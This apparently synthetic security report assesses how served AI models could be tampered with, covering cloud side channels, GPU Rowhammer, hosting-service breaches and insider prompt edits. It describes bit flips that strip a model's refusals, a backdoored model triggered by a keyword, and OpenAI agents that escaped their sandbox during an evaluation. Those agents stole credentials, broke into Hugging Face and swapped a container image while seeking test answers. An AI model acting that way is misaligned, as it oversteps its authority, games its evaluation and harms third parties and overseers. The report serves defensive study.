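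On Amazon's C5 machines, the same attack revealed that other virtual machines existed but could not read any of their data, because Amazon's hypervisor does not map customers' memory into its own address space.

The researchers rented entire servers, with both companies' permission, and attacked only their own virtual machines. Both companies confirmed that their shared servers use the same hardware and software, so the leak would work there too. But the researchers put the attacker and victim on the same server themselves, so their success rate does not include the difficulty of getting onto a chosen victim's server. Ristenpart and colleagues measured that difficulty in 2009, when EC2 was much smaller.

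Google agreed that the attack directly threatened its customers. It paid the researchers more than $150,000, the largest award its cloud bug-bounty programme had ever made, and added a defence that keeps sensitive data out of the hypervisor's reach most of the time. Writing for AWS in *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded*, Saidi said that customers' data on Nitro, its current virtualisation system, was not at risk. VUSec, the Amsterdam research group behind the work, agreed that Amazon's customers faced no direct risk but considered Nitro's security weakened.

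Nobody outside the companies knows how many vulnerable servers remain. As a rough guide, Hertogh and colleagues counted the types of Intel machine on offer and found that 4 of AWS's 10 general-purpose types and 4 of Google's 20 may run on affected processors.

### VMScape and the findings of 2026

In 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich demonstrated another attack, VMScape, which lets a customer's virtual machine read the memory of QEMU, a program that forms part of many Linux-based hypervisors. According to SecurityWeek's *VMScape*, the attack read 32 bytes per second on an AMD Zen 4 processor and found and extracted a disk-encryption key in about 18 minutes. The leak runs from the hypervisor to a customer, so it does not automatically expose other customers' data.

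VMScape affected AMD's Zen processors and several Intel generations, including recent ones, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* page. The researchers reported the problem in June 2025, and the main Linux distributions released patches. Intel said in *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) that existing protections could deal with the problem and that its engineers had helped Linux developers apply them.

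At 32 bytes per second, an attacker would need almost a thousand years to copy a one-terabyte model through this leak. A side channel this slow could realistically expose passwords and keys, which are short, but not the weights of a frontier model.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs many customers' small programs, called Workers, on shared servers. *Cloudflare Workers Spectre Attack Leaks JWT From Co-Located Worker at 12 Bits/Second* (The Hacker News, August 2026) reports that researchers used a Spectre attack on the live service to read an access token from a neighbouring Worker, 360 times faster than a similar attack in 2021. The researchers owned both Workers and had planted the token themselves. Cloudflare (2026) described the work as a reassessment done in 2024 and 2025, and said the company had since strengthened its defences.

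Other findings from the autumn of 2026 are less relevant to co-tenants. Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, describes an attack on web browsers, language runtimes and the core of the operating system. In November, Google Cloud warned of three flaws in AMD's Turin server processors. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) describes leaks between programs inside a virtual machine, where the programs usually belong to the same customer. Neither report describes one cloud customer reading another's data, but both show that this kind of flaw is still being found in processors.

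GPUs also have side channels. In published experiments, a program used timing and similar signals to infer features of a neural network on the same GPU, such as the network's structure. This reveals far less than reading a large model's weights would, and the attack works only on a shared GPU. The server's main processor is probably the more relevant target, because it normally runs the software that manages a model and handles the passwords that software uses.

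### What the defences cost

Patches are the least burdensome defence when they work. The VMScape fix typically slows a machine by about 1%, according to Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI*. But a patch usually blocks only one known route. In 2020 Google tried to rid its hypervisor of every code fragment of the kind later used in the L1TF work, but Hertogh and colleagues still found one they could exploit. Some patches also require customers to act. For the Turin flaws, Google's customers had to update their operating systems, then stop and restart their virtual machines.

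Keeping customers' memory out of the hypervisor's reach is a stronger measure, and it slows the system only slightly. It protected Amazon's customers from an attack before anyone had published it. But the hypervisor needs access to some memory to work, so the difficulty is deciding which data is sensitive.

Providers can also give customers separate cores. AWS never lets two customers use a core at the same time, so they do not share its L1 cache, though some smaller virtual machines share a larger cache with other customers' machines. On AWS's cheapest virtual machines, customers may take turns on a core, and the hypervisor clears what the previous customer left behind.

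Even when customers are separated from each other, the hypervisor may run on the same core as an attacker. Many cores can run two streams of instructions at once, and the attack on Google Cloud exploited this. Providers could turn the feature off, or leave one stream idle whenever the hypervisor uses the other, but Hertogh and colleagues say both measures significantly reduce performance.

AWS and Google both let customers rent a whole server, called a dedicated host, which removes the co-tenant. This doesn't slow the customer's work, but the customer pays for the whole server even when using half of it. Ristenpart and colleagues calculated that, with good planning, a customer need never waste more than the price of one server for each type of virtual machine. That is a real expense for a small business but almost nothing for a company that serves a frontier model on thousands of machines.

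Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a small component that controls all access to customers' memory on servers with Amazon's Graviton5 processors. Amazon has proved mathematically that this component prevents unauthorised parties from reading or changing a virtual machine's private data. The proof should rule out many software mistakes, but it assumes that the hardware behaves correctly. Meltdown and L1TF were hardware flaws, and a similar flaw in a new processor could break the guarantee even if the proof contains no errors.

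### Demonstrations and crimes

Researchers carried out all of these attacks, either on their own machines or with permission. Hertogh and colleagues wrote that there had been no reports of realistic transient execution attacks on real clouds before their work, so they knew of no confirmed criminal cases. The later attack on Cloudflare was also a research project.

This record is less reassuring than it looks, because a criminal who ran the researchers' attack might have gone unnoticed. The researchers spent several months developing and running it on Google's and Amazon's live systems, and neither company's monitoring detected it, although Google had been watching for some kinds of L1TF attack since 2018.

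Still, such crimes are probably rare. VUSec acknowledges that the attacks require expert knowledge, leak data slowly and unreliably, and work only on a processor that the attacker shares with the victim. Most criminals can steal a password with far less effort. A state that wants a particular key and can wait for it is a more plausible user of these methods, and is also less likely to be caught.

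### From reading to changing

In these experiments the attackers obtained information but did not alter the victim's data. A co-tenant who could read all of a model's weights through a side channel still could not change them that way. The experiments therefore do not show that a co-tenant could tamper with a model, but they do show that the barriers between customers sometimes fail, which is a reason to doubt any claim that a co-tenant could never affect one.

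The main qualification is that an attacker who reads a password or key can often use it to change things. With the private key from the Google Cloud experiment, for example, an attacker could impersonate the website it belonged to. If a server held a password for the system that deploys a model, a co-tenant who read it might gain an insider's access, which is a reason to keep such passwords off shared machines.

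Hertogh and colleagues note that reading the host's memory can also show an attacker where to find the data to corrupt. The attacker would still need a separate flaw to corrupt it. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes an attack that lets someone who already controls the server modify a protected virtual machine's memory. An ordinary co-tenant does not control the server and would have to rely on something like Rowhammer, a fault in the memory chips.

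## Laboratory experiments that corrupted GPU memory

Rowhammer lets a program change data in memory that it has no permission to write to. Researchers spent about a decade studying it in the main memory of ordinary computers and phones. Since 2025, three groups have produced it on NVIDIA graphics cards, first to ruin image classifiers and later to take over the whole computer. They succeeded only on desktop and workstation cards, which differ from the chips that serve frontier models.

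### How a bit flips, and what ECC does about it

A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in tightly packed rows. The charge leaks, so the chip refreshes every row many times a second. If a program accesses one row often enough between refreshes, cells in neighbouring rows leak faster, and some of their bits flip between 0 and 1. Those rows may belong to another user, but the operating system's access checks don't prevent the flips because the program accesses only its own memory.

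The fault has become easier to trigger as manufacturers have made memory cells smaller. *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues) cites measurements of about 139,000 accesses to flip a bit in DDR3, an older type of main memory, and 10,000 in its successor, DDR4. Manufacturers now build in circuits meant to detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around them.

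Error-correcting code (ECC) is a further defence. The memory stores a few extra bits calculated from each small group of data and checks them when a program reads the group. The version on NVIDIA's workstation cards can correct one flipped bit in a group and detect two. Three flips can look the same as a single error, in which case ECC changes the wrong bit and returns corrupted data as valid. This risk is acceptable for accidental errors, which rarely affect the same few bytes twice, but an attacker can cause far more flips than chance would.

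### Flip Feng Shui

Flip Feng Shui, which Razavi, Gras and colleagues presented in 2016, showed that one virtual machine could alter the memory of another on the same server.

The attack relied on deduplication, in which the host saves space by keeping a single copy of data that is identical for two customers. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) note in *GPUHammer* that the target was cryptographic code. A flipped bit weakened a public key, so the attacker could easily work out the matching private key.

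The experiment used DDR3 memory, which is now old, and a provider could block this version of the attack by turning off deduplication. It also targeted a server's main memory, and nobody showed that Rowhammer worked on a graphics card's memory until nine years later.

### Eight flips on a workstation card

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, at the University of Toronto, tested three NVIDIA cards with error correction (ECC) turned off. The RTX A6000 is a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory, and some clouds also rent it out. The researchers tested four of its memory banks (separate sections of the memory) for about 30 hours each and got eight bit flips in total. They got none on a laptop RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data-centre card with a different kind of memory.

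Eight flips were enough to seriously damage five well-known image classifiers running on the A6000 while the attacker's program took turns on the same card. A single flip in the right place cut the accuracy of ResNet50 from 80% to below 0.1%, and the other four classifiers did just as badly. Random guessing among the test's 1,000 categories would score about 0.1%, so the damaged models did no better than chance.

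The result depended heavily on where a flip landed. Of four flips tested, two ruined every model's accuracy and two changed it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The attacker could not choose which weight to corrupt, so the researchers tried up to 50 positions for each model, which took about half an hour. With the most closely studied flip, eight attempts were enough on average.

This is crude sabotage. An operator would quickly notice a classifier that is wrong 999 times in 1,000 and could restore the weights by reloading the stored file. But the card would still have the same weak memory cells, so an attacker who kept access could corrupt the weights again.

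### Why one bit can matter

The classifiers stored each weight as a 16-bit number. One bit gives the sign, five give the exponent, which sets the number's rough size, and ten give the fraction, which fills in the detail. For ordinary values the number is:

value = ± (1 + fraction / 1,024) × 2^(exponent − 15)

The weight 0.5 has a fraction of zero and a stored exponent of 14, which is 01110 in binary. If the first of those five bits flips, the exponent becomes 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2^15, which is 32,768. A flip in the last bit of the fraction would only change 0.5 to about 0.5005.

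The top exponent bit adds 16 to the exponent, so flipping it from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 2^16, or 65,536. Trained weights are mostly much smaller than 1, so this bit is 0 in nearly all of them and an attacker can target almost any weight. Because a neural network multiplies inputs by weights and adds the results, one enormous weight dominates every sum it enters, and later layers compute from the wrong totals.

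The amount of damage depends on the number format of the weights. Lin and colleagues tried the same attack on models with 32-bit weights and did much less damage, because none of the flips they had found fell on the top exponent bit. They expected that a longer search would find one that did. In a common 8-bit format with four exponent bits, flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 would multiply a weight by 256, turning 0.5 into 128. Companies often convert weights to more compact formats for serving, so the 16-bit results are only a rough guide to how much the attack would damage a served frontier model.

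### From flipped bits to control of the machine

Three attacks published in 2026 went much further by targeting the GPU's page tables, the records that determine which parts of memory each program can use. An attacker who corrupts the right entry can read and write other programs' memory, and no longer needs a bit flip to land by chance in a useful weight.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) corrupted the memory of an A6000 with ECC off. They read secret keys from an NVIDIA cryptography library and copied a language model's weights out of GPU memory. They also altered a single instruction in a mathematics library that many models use, which cut image classifiers' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. This change left the weights untouched, so even a perfect check of the weights in GPU memory would have missed it. They also gained root access (full administrative control) on the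 host computer.

The 2025 result came from a single A6000, which might have been unusually vulnerable. Hu and colleagues tested 25 cards to find out how common the weakness was. They produced bit flips on 16 of 17 A6000s, but on none of the eight cards from the next generation, Ada. The vulnerable cards had between 233 and 4,051 flips per gigabyte over six hours. On an A6000, the researchers gained access to all of the host computer's memory in about a minute on average.

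*GeForge*, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, also reports bit flips on an ordinary desktop card, the RTX 3060. According to Tom's Hardware, the totals were 1,171 flips on that card and 202 on an A6000.

Of the three attacks, only GPUBreach could take over the host with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU is a hardware unit that limits which parts of a computer's main memory a device such as a GPU can reach. GPUBreach worked despite it because the driver, the trusted software on the host that manages the card, accepted data that a compromised GPU could alter. GDDRHammer and GeForge needed the IOMMU to be off, which is the default setting according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

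For any of these takeovers, an attacker only has to run an ordinary program on the GPU, even on a computer with no other customers. Insiders could therefore use these attacks too, such as an employee who is allowed to run jobs on a machine but not to open the weights or change the serving software. With root access, that employee could alter the weights, the system prompt or the code, and could interfere with any monitoring on the same machine.

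Lin and colleagues told NVIDIA about GPUBreach in November 2025, and later told Google, AWS and Microsoft. NVIDIA replied that it might update its security notice. Google paid $600, compared with more than $150,000 for the L1TF attack on its cloud, which suggests that it considered GPUBreach much less dangerous to its customers.

### Failures with ECC switched on

All earlier attacks failed against cards with ECC on because they produced too few flips to put two or three in the same small group of data. In August 2026, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that defenders can no longer count on flips being that rare. With ECC off, it produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. The top figure approaches the 550,000 that researchers have reached in DDR4 main memory.

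All five attacks worked on the A6000, so it allows a rough comparison. The counts come from different individual cards.

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on an A6000, ECC off | Most serious result | Conditions for that result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Image classifiers reduced to guessing | ECC off; attacker shares the card |
| GeForge | 18 | Access to all host memory | ECC off; IOMMU off |
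| GPUBreach | 45 | Root access to the host | ECC off; IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Access to all host memory | ECC off; IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Root access to the host | ECC on; IOMMU on or off, depending on the error |

The researchers then turned ECC on and tested four banks of an A6000. ECC detected 94 errors it could not correct. These errors came about once an hour, and each one stops every program on the card until someone resets it. Lin and colleagues estimate that an attacker could keep a cloud GPU out of service more than a fifth of the time. The researchers bypassed a feature that retires faulty rows during these tests, but they argue that an attacker without special permissions could also get past it.

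ECC also missed one error completely. Three bits had flipped in one group, and ECC changed a fourth and recorded a successful correction. The four banks tested are about 1% of the card's memory, so the rest probably contains more places where this can happen. A company could find an error of this kind in a model by comparing its running weights with a trusted copy, or by testing the model's answers if the change is large. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* therefore goes too far in calling it "a wrong weight nobody will find".

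Both silent and detected errors could lead to root access on the host. Silent errors could do so with the IOMMU on. After a detected error, the card keeps running for about a hundredth of a second, which was long enough to gain root access, but only with the IOMMU off. Finding usable weak spots took about four days, and the attack then took under two minutes. The researchers assumed the computer had only one customer, so they did not show one tenant altering another's model on a card with ECC on.

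News reports disagree about which cards the takeover worked on with ECC enabled. The Next Web says it worked on all four. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) mentions only the A6000, which matches the paper. The other three cards belonged to a cloud provider that gave customers no option to turn ECC on, so the researchers could not test those cards with it.

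### NVIDIA's advice and the price of ECC

NVIDIA first responded in July 2025 by telling customers to turn on ECC, which was sound advice for the attacks known then. According to its notice, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), the risk "varies based on DRAM device, platform, design specification, and system settings". TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that the advice covered workstation and data-centre cards from several generations, and that nobody was known to be using the attack.

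Lin and colleagues reported GPUThor to NVIDIA and the main cloud companies in April 2026, and NVIDIA issued a new notice on 21 August. OSG (2026), an organisation that pools computers for scientific research, summarised the notice for its members. NVIDIA still recommends ECC, but now together with the IOMMU. It also tells customers to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, to review who shares a GPU, and to use data-centre products where they need more assurance. OSG warns against treating ECC as a complete defence and says that a driver update alone will not solve the problem.

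According to OSG, NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route from the GPU to the host. The evidence supports "limit" better than "block", because both GPUBreach and the silent error in GPUThor led to root access with the IOMMU on.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar found that ECC slowed machine-learning programs on the A6000 by 3% to 10%. It also takes up about 6% of the card's memory, or around 3 of its 48 gigabytes. A cloud provider that competes on price therefore has a reason to leave ECC off. The GPUBreach team found two providers, which it did not name, that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. AWS and Google let customers turn it off. A customer whose provider offers no ECC setting cannot follow NVIDIA's main recommendation.

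Monitoring takes fewer resources and looks promising, because these attacks leave detectable signs. The A6000 attacked with ECC on marked itself as defective within 18 hours. A sudden rise in corrected errors should also alert an administrator, although GPUThor found that the card's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. A full solution probably requires new hardware, with stronger error correction or memory that counts how often programs access each row.

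### Choosing which bits to flip in a language model

Making a language model serve an attacker would take carefully chosen changes, so random damage to a classifier is little evidence of whether it can be done. Researchers have studied such changes mostly in simulation, by editing bits in a copy of a model and observing how it behaves. In *PrisonBreak* (2025), Coalson, Woo and colleagues report that no more than 25 targeted bit flips can make language models answer requests they would normally refuse. Other researchers have planted backdoors in smaller neural networks by flipping bits.

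Targeted bit flips would be more worrying than the GPUHammer result because a model that has lost its refusals can otherwise behave normally. A couple of dozen chosen bits among billions would also be much harder to detect than the crude edits that Banerjee and Aarne had in mind.

The simulations usually assume that an attacker can flip exactly the bits they choose. In real chips, the weak cells sit at fixed places, so the *GPUHammer* attack had to try one position after another until a flip did damage. Attacks on vulnerable workstation cards are getting closer to what the simulations assume. *GPUBreach*, by Lin and colleagues, reports that researchers have already used Rowhammer on a GPU to remove a language model's refusals, and that its own attack could write anywhere in the card's memory.

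An attacker would presumably also need to study a model's weights to work out which 25 bits matter. The weights are public for the open models in such research but secret for Claude or GPT, so an outsider might have to steal a frontier model before altering it this precisely. An insider who can already read the weights would probably have easier ways to change them than Rowhammer.

### Data-centre chips

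The largest models mostly run on data-centre chips with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked layers of memory. No published GPU experiment has flipped a bit in HBM. The Toronto researchers failed on the A100 in 2025. They also failed with the much stronger GPUThor attack on the A30, another data-centre card with HBM, and on several newer cards with other kinds of memory.

These failures are encouraging but don't prove that HBM is safe. The 2025 test covered only four banks of one A100, and the 2026 test covered one gigabyte of an A30. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar suggest that HBM may need more accesses before a bit flips, or may have built-in defences that their attack did not defeat. They also note that newer memory often corrects single errors inside the chip, which could hide flips. The A6000 results are a reason for caution, because the number of flips induced per gigabyte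 rose from 16 to more than 114,000 in about a year.

Tests on HBM chips outside a working GPU suggest that HBM has the same weakness. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar cite laboratory measurements in which bits in HBM2, an older version, began to flip after about 20,000 accesses. In *ColumnDisturb*, Yuksel, Olgun and colleagues (2025) studied a related disturbance in four HBM2 chips and counted 1.6 to 2.4 times as many flips as in chips left idle. But they stopped refreshing the memory for one to four seconds, whereas a working chip refreshes each row within a few hundredths of a second. Their result is therefore useful for understanding the physics of HBM, but it provides very little evidence about whether an attack on a running server would succeed.

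The A100 has attracted particular attention because companies used so many of them. The Next Web relays a report that GPUThor's takeover could still work on it. According to the GPUThor paper, the A100's ECC has the same weakness against three flips in one group, so a takeover would be possible if someone could cause those flips, but nobody has publicly caused even one on an A100.

A co-tenant also needs its data to be in the same bank of memory as the victim's to corrupt the victim's data directly. NVIDIA's hardware partitioning keeps customers' data apart, and its confidential-computing mode assigns whole cards to one customer. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar say that both prevent the kind of tampering they demonstrated. A company that fills entire servers with a frontier model gets the same protection by default. All the published attacks were on NVIDIA cards, so they are not direct evidence about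 the Google and Amazon chips on which Claude partly runs.

For now, Rowhammer is therefore unlikely to threaten a frontier model on dedicated data-centre servers. It is already a threat to a small company that serves an open model on a rented A6000, particularly if strangers can use the same card and the provider has left ECC off. Such a company probably also has fewer people watching for memory errors, and an attacker could download the same model and study it at leisure.

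## Security researchers' tests of live AI hosting services

A small company that wants to offer an open model can upload it to a hosting service, which runs it and returns the answers, instead of renting and managing a graphics card. Since 2024, security researchers have got past the barriers between customers on several of these services by exploiting ordinary software mistakes, without needing processor side channels or flipped bits. In some cases they could change other customers' software or answers as well as read their data. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, one of the largest such services.

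### Containers, and models that run code

Hosting services usually run each customer's model in a container, which packages a program with the files it needs and keeps it apart from other programs on the machine. Unlike virtual machines, containers on the same machine normally share one kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. A single flaw or careless setting can therefore let a program out of its container and onto the host.

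The service starts each container from an image, a stored copy of the program and its files, and keeps the images in a registry. Anyone who can overwrite an image there controls what runs the next time a container starts from it.

A model file can contain code as well as weights. Pickle, an older format that many people still use for models, can include instructions that the computer runs as it loads the file. Replicate, another hosting service, accepts whole containers from its customers, so it runs their code by design. *SAPwned*, one of several studies by the cloud security company Wiz, treats running a customer's model as equivalent to running any program the customer writes.

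Wiz uploaded a doctored copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to Hugging Face. The model answered ordinary questions normally, so a casual user would have noticed nothing. When a message contained a certain keyword, the model ran a command on Hugging Face's server instead of answering. Hugging Face scans pickle files and labels the dangerous ones, but at the time it still ran models it had labelled as dangerous.

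In its reply, Hugging Face said it had considered banning pickle but did not want to cut off the many people who use it. It chose instead to scan files, warn users, promote a safer format called Safetensors, and more strictly isolate the machines that run models. This is defensible for an open platform, but it means Hugging Face knowingly accepts files that may be malicious. Its security therefore depends heavily on the barriers around each container.

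### Reaching other customers

These services are designed to run customers' own code, so a breach begins when that code reaches something outside its container. Wiz tested two parts of Hugging Face. The first, the Inference API, lets people try models that others have uploaded. A common insecure setting gave Wiz's container the permissions of the server it was running on, and the researchers obtained stored passwords and keys. Wiz concluded that an attacker could then have reached other customers' private models, but it did not describe changing anyone's weights.

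The second part, Spaces, hosts applications that use AI models. The researchers found that running applications were well isolated, but the system that built them was weaker. It stored its images in a registry shared by many customers, and Wiz could overwrite every image there. An attacker could have replaced a customer's application with a program that used any model or altered any answer.

Hugging Face had fixed all these problems by the time Wiz published its work in April 2024. Neither company reported that anyone had exploited them. TechTarget reported that in June Hugging Face detected suspicious activity on Spaces and had to reset keys and tokens. It is unclear whether this was connected to the flaws Wiz had found.

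The test of Replicate came closest to tampering with a model's answers during serving. Replicate held requests from many customers in a shared queue, and Wiz's researchers found a way to change entries in it from inside their own container. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes how they could read another account's prompt and change the answer it received. They tried this only on an account they owned, but an attacker could have done the same to other customers. Wiz reported the flaw in January 2024, Replicate fixed it promptly, and no customer data was compromised.

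As with the Claude Code faults, the weights stayed the same, but here an outsider with an ordinary account could have caused the harm on purpose.

SAP, the German software company, had a wider failure in AI Core, its service for building and running models. Wiz reported five flaws in January and February 2024, and SAP released patches for all of them on 15 May. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers could read and modify images in SAP's internal registry and in one at Google, as well as files on SAP's package server. They also gained administrator control of the AI Core cluster, the group of machines that ran the service, which presumably would have let an attacker replace a customer's model. The researchers also reached customers' credentials for their AWS and Microsoft Azure accounts, so the damage could have spread beyond SAP.

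At all three companies, many customers' containers shared a registry, queue or package server that was a weak point. A host can isolate each container well and still fail to keep customers apart if the containers all depend on a service that trusts them all.

### A component that many hosts use

Containers need help from the host to use a GPU. On NVIDIA hardware, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit usually provides that help, and to do so it must work across the barrier between the container and the host. Ben Sasson and Riancho (2025) described a flaw in this toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, in *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference. They demonstrated it at DigitalOcean, a cloud provider, where a malicious container escaped onto the machine running it.

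Someone who controls the host machine can usually read and change anything in its containers, including a model. Other customers are in immediate danger only if their containers run on that machine, though an attacker may be able to reach other machines from it.

NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.16.2 of the toolkit, and the researchers worked with NVIDIA, Replicate and DigitalOcean on the repairs. A mistake in such a common component puts many providers at risk at once, and each has to install the update before its customers are safe. Ben Sasson and Riancho ended their talk by announcing another flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266.

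The researchers advise providers not to rely on containers alone. Running the container inside a virtual machine adds a second barrier, as does gVisor, software that sits between a container and the host's kernel. These measures would make an escape harder but would not have protected Replicate's queue, which the researchers attacked over the network without escaping to the host.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

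Wiz's researchers limited what they did to avoid harming customers, whereas the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face took no such precaution for its users. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had turned off some of their usual safeguards. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

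The agents were supposed to have no internet access. They could install software only through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran on its own network. On 8 July they found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory and began looking for the test's answers, which they guessed Hugging Face might have.

A technical report from OpenAI describes what followed. On 10 July an agent found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. The next day, agents uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal some of the company's own credentials. A different flaw then let them run commands on those servers. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one container to administrator or host-level access in several clusters. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private data, and took credentials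 for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging.

Like Wiz two years earlier, the agents got in through a customer upload that made one of Hugging Face's servers run the customer's code. Wiz had uploaded a model and the agents uploaded a dataset, so it is not enough for a service to treat only models as untrusted programs.

The agents also took over a customer's application on Modal, another cloud company, and used it as a relay. They got full control inside that customer's container, but Modal confirmed that its platform and the isolation between customers held. This is mildly encouraging, although it is unclear how hard the agents tried to get further.

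Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of its own AI-based monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, reports that the attackers moved through its systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day, which suggests that this did not always happen before.

OpenAI was slower to understand its own part in the incident. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It did not connect the attack with its own models until 20 July, a day after an alert about activity on its systems. OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by agents in the same evaluation, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders discovered that someone had gained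 administrator control of Artifactory. They took it offline and blocked the known routes, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later.

The monitoring therefore worked, at least in part, but the people who read the alerts did not understand them. A company that checks its models for tampering could easily make the same mistake, especially if its staff are used to odd behaviour during tests.

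### Whether the agents could have altered a hosted model

On 16 July, Hugging Face said it had verified that its container images and published packages were clean, and that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. The second assurance is weaker because it depends on where investigators looked and what the logs recorded, whereas a company can verify an image by comparing it with a trusted copy. It also does not cover private models, which Hugging Face hosts too. The company gave both assurances three days after the agents' last known actions on its systems and before it knew whose agents they were.

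There is better evidence about what the agents could do, because they confirmed that the 14 users' accounts had write access (permission to change files on the platform). If any of those users hosted a model, the agents could probably have replaced it, and the change would have looked like an update by its owner.

The agents could also change parts of the platform. They started a container with high privileges in one of its clusters, which, as OpenAI acknowledges, showed that they could modify Hugging Face's computing infrastructure. On 13 July they changed a private code repository and opened a draft request to merge their change into the main code. That triggered an automated process that ran some of their code. The change never reached a release or the live service. As Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the fact that no unauthorised package shipped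 does not mean the agents had no write access.

The agents could probably have altered some hosted models, but nobody has found evidence that they did. It is less clear whether they could have altered any model they chose, because that depends on what their stolen cloud credentials allowed them to do. Administrator access to one cluster does not necessarily include permission to rewrite files stored elsewhere.

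The agents' restraint is not very reassuring, because they wanted the answers to a test, and corrupting a stranger's model would not have helped them with any of its tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board during the incident, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

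The agents did try tampering where it helped them. Beginning on 9 July, they replaced a trusted container image in OpenAI's package store with one they controlled, under the same name, so any later test meant to use the trusted image could have run theirs instead. OpenAI confirmed that the substitution had worked but found no evidence that any other workload had used the replacement image.

Of these cases, this is the closest parallel to a model swap. The agents swapped a program used in testing, not a model's weights, but a company that fetches its model by name alone would have the same weakness. A hash check would catch such a swap unless the attacker could also change the approved hash.

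On 19 July the agents gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's research environment. OpenAI reported no effect on customer data or on how its products worked. Its production systems, which serve ChatGPT and other products, run in a separate environment with more safeguards. In response, the company tightened access to model weights and required research workloads to run inside small virtual machines.

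### How much this applies to frontier models

The services Wiz tested mostly host small or open models, and they let strangers upload files. A company such as Anthropic loads weights it trained itself, which closes the route Wiz used to get into Hugging Face.

Frontier companies do run other kinds of untrusted code, though. Their models write and run programs for users, and OpenAI found that an agent under test can attack the system around it. The risk to a served model depends on how well the company separates the machines that run this code from those that hold the weights, including through any registry or package store they share.

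A company can also bring an attacker's model into its own systems. *ModeLeak*, by Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, describes a case on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and hosting models. A poisoned model that a customer deployed from a public repository could copy out the customer's other models, including adapters (small sets of extra weights that customise a larger model). The finding concerned copying, not alteration. Renting a dedicated server would not have prevented this, because the customer itself would have put the malicious model next to the others.

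The published tests can't be used to estimate how common such flaws are. Wiz reported on services where it had found a way in, and researchers rarely publish tests that find nothing. Wiz also has a reason to stress the danger, because it sells protection against these problems, and its account of the Hugging Face tests mentions that Hugging Face had started using its products. But the flaws were real, since the companies concerned acknowledged and fixed them. There is also a bias in the other direction, because a provider that finds a flaw in its own service can fix it without telling anyone.

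A repair is also weak evidence that a service is now safe. Hugging Face had fixed everything Wiz found in 2024, but the agents got in through other flaws in 2026. OpenAI had rebuilt Artifactory and tightened access to it by 8 July, but that same day its agents found another way to reach the internet.

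## Reported insider cases and the duty to report them

In five public cases, people inside AI companies misused their access or allegedly did so. Two involved changes to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, and the other three took place at ByteDance, Google and OpenAI. Nobody altered the weights of a model that was answering users in any of these cases. They took much less technical skill than the break-ins at hosting services, because the employer had already given the person access.

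### Two changes to Grok's prompt

The Grok cases are the closest to tampering during serving, since they changed a live model's answers to users. In February 2025, users who asked Grok about its instructions found one to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone, believing it would help. xAI removed it after users pointed it out.

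The second change came three months later, at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, according to an xAI statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*. It affected the Grok account that replies to users who tag it on the social network X. *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’* (Wiggers, 2025) reports that Grok then answered dozens of posts with remarks about the false claim of "white genocide" in South Africa, even when the posts were about something else. One of the posts, from a baseball podcast, asked for a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). The replies continued for a few hours.

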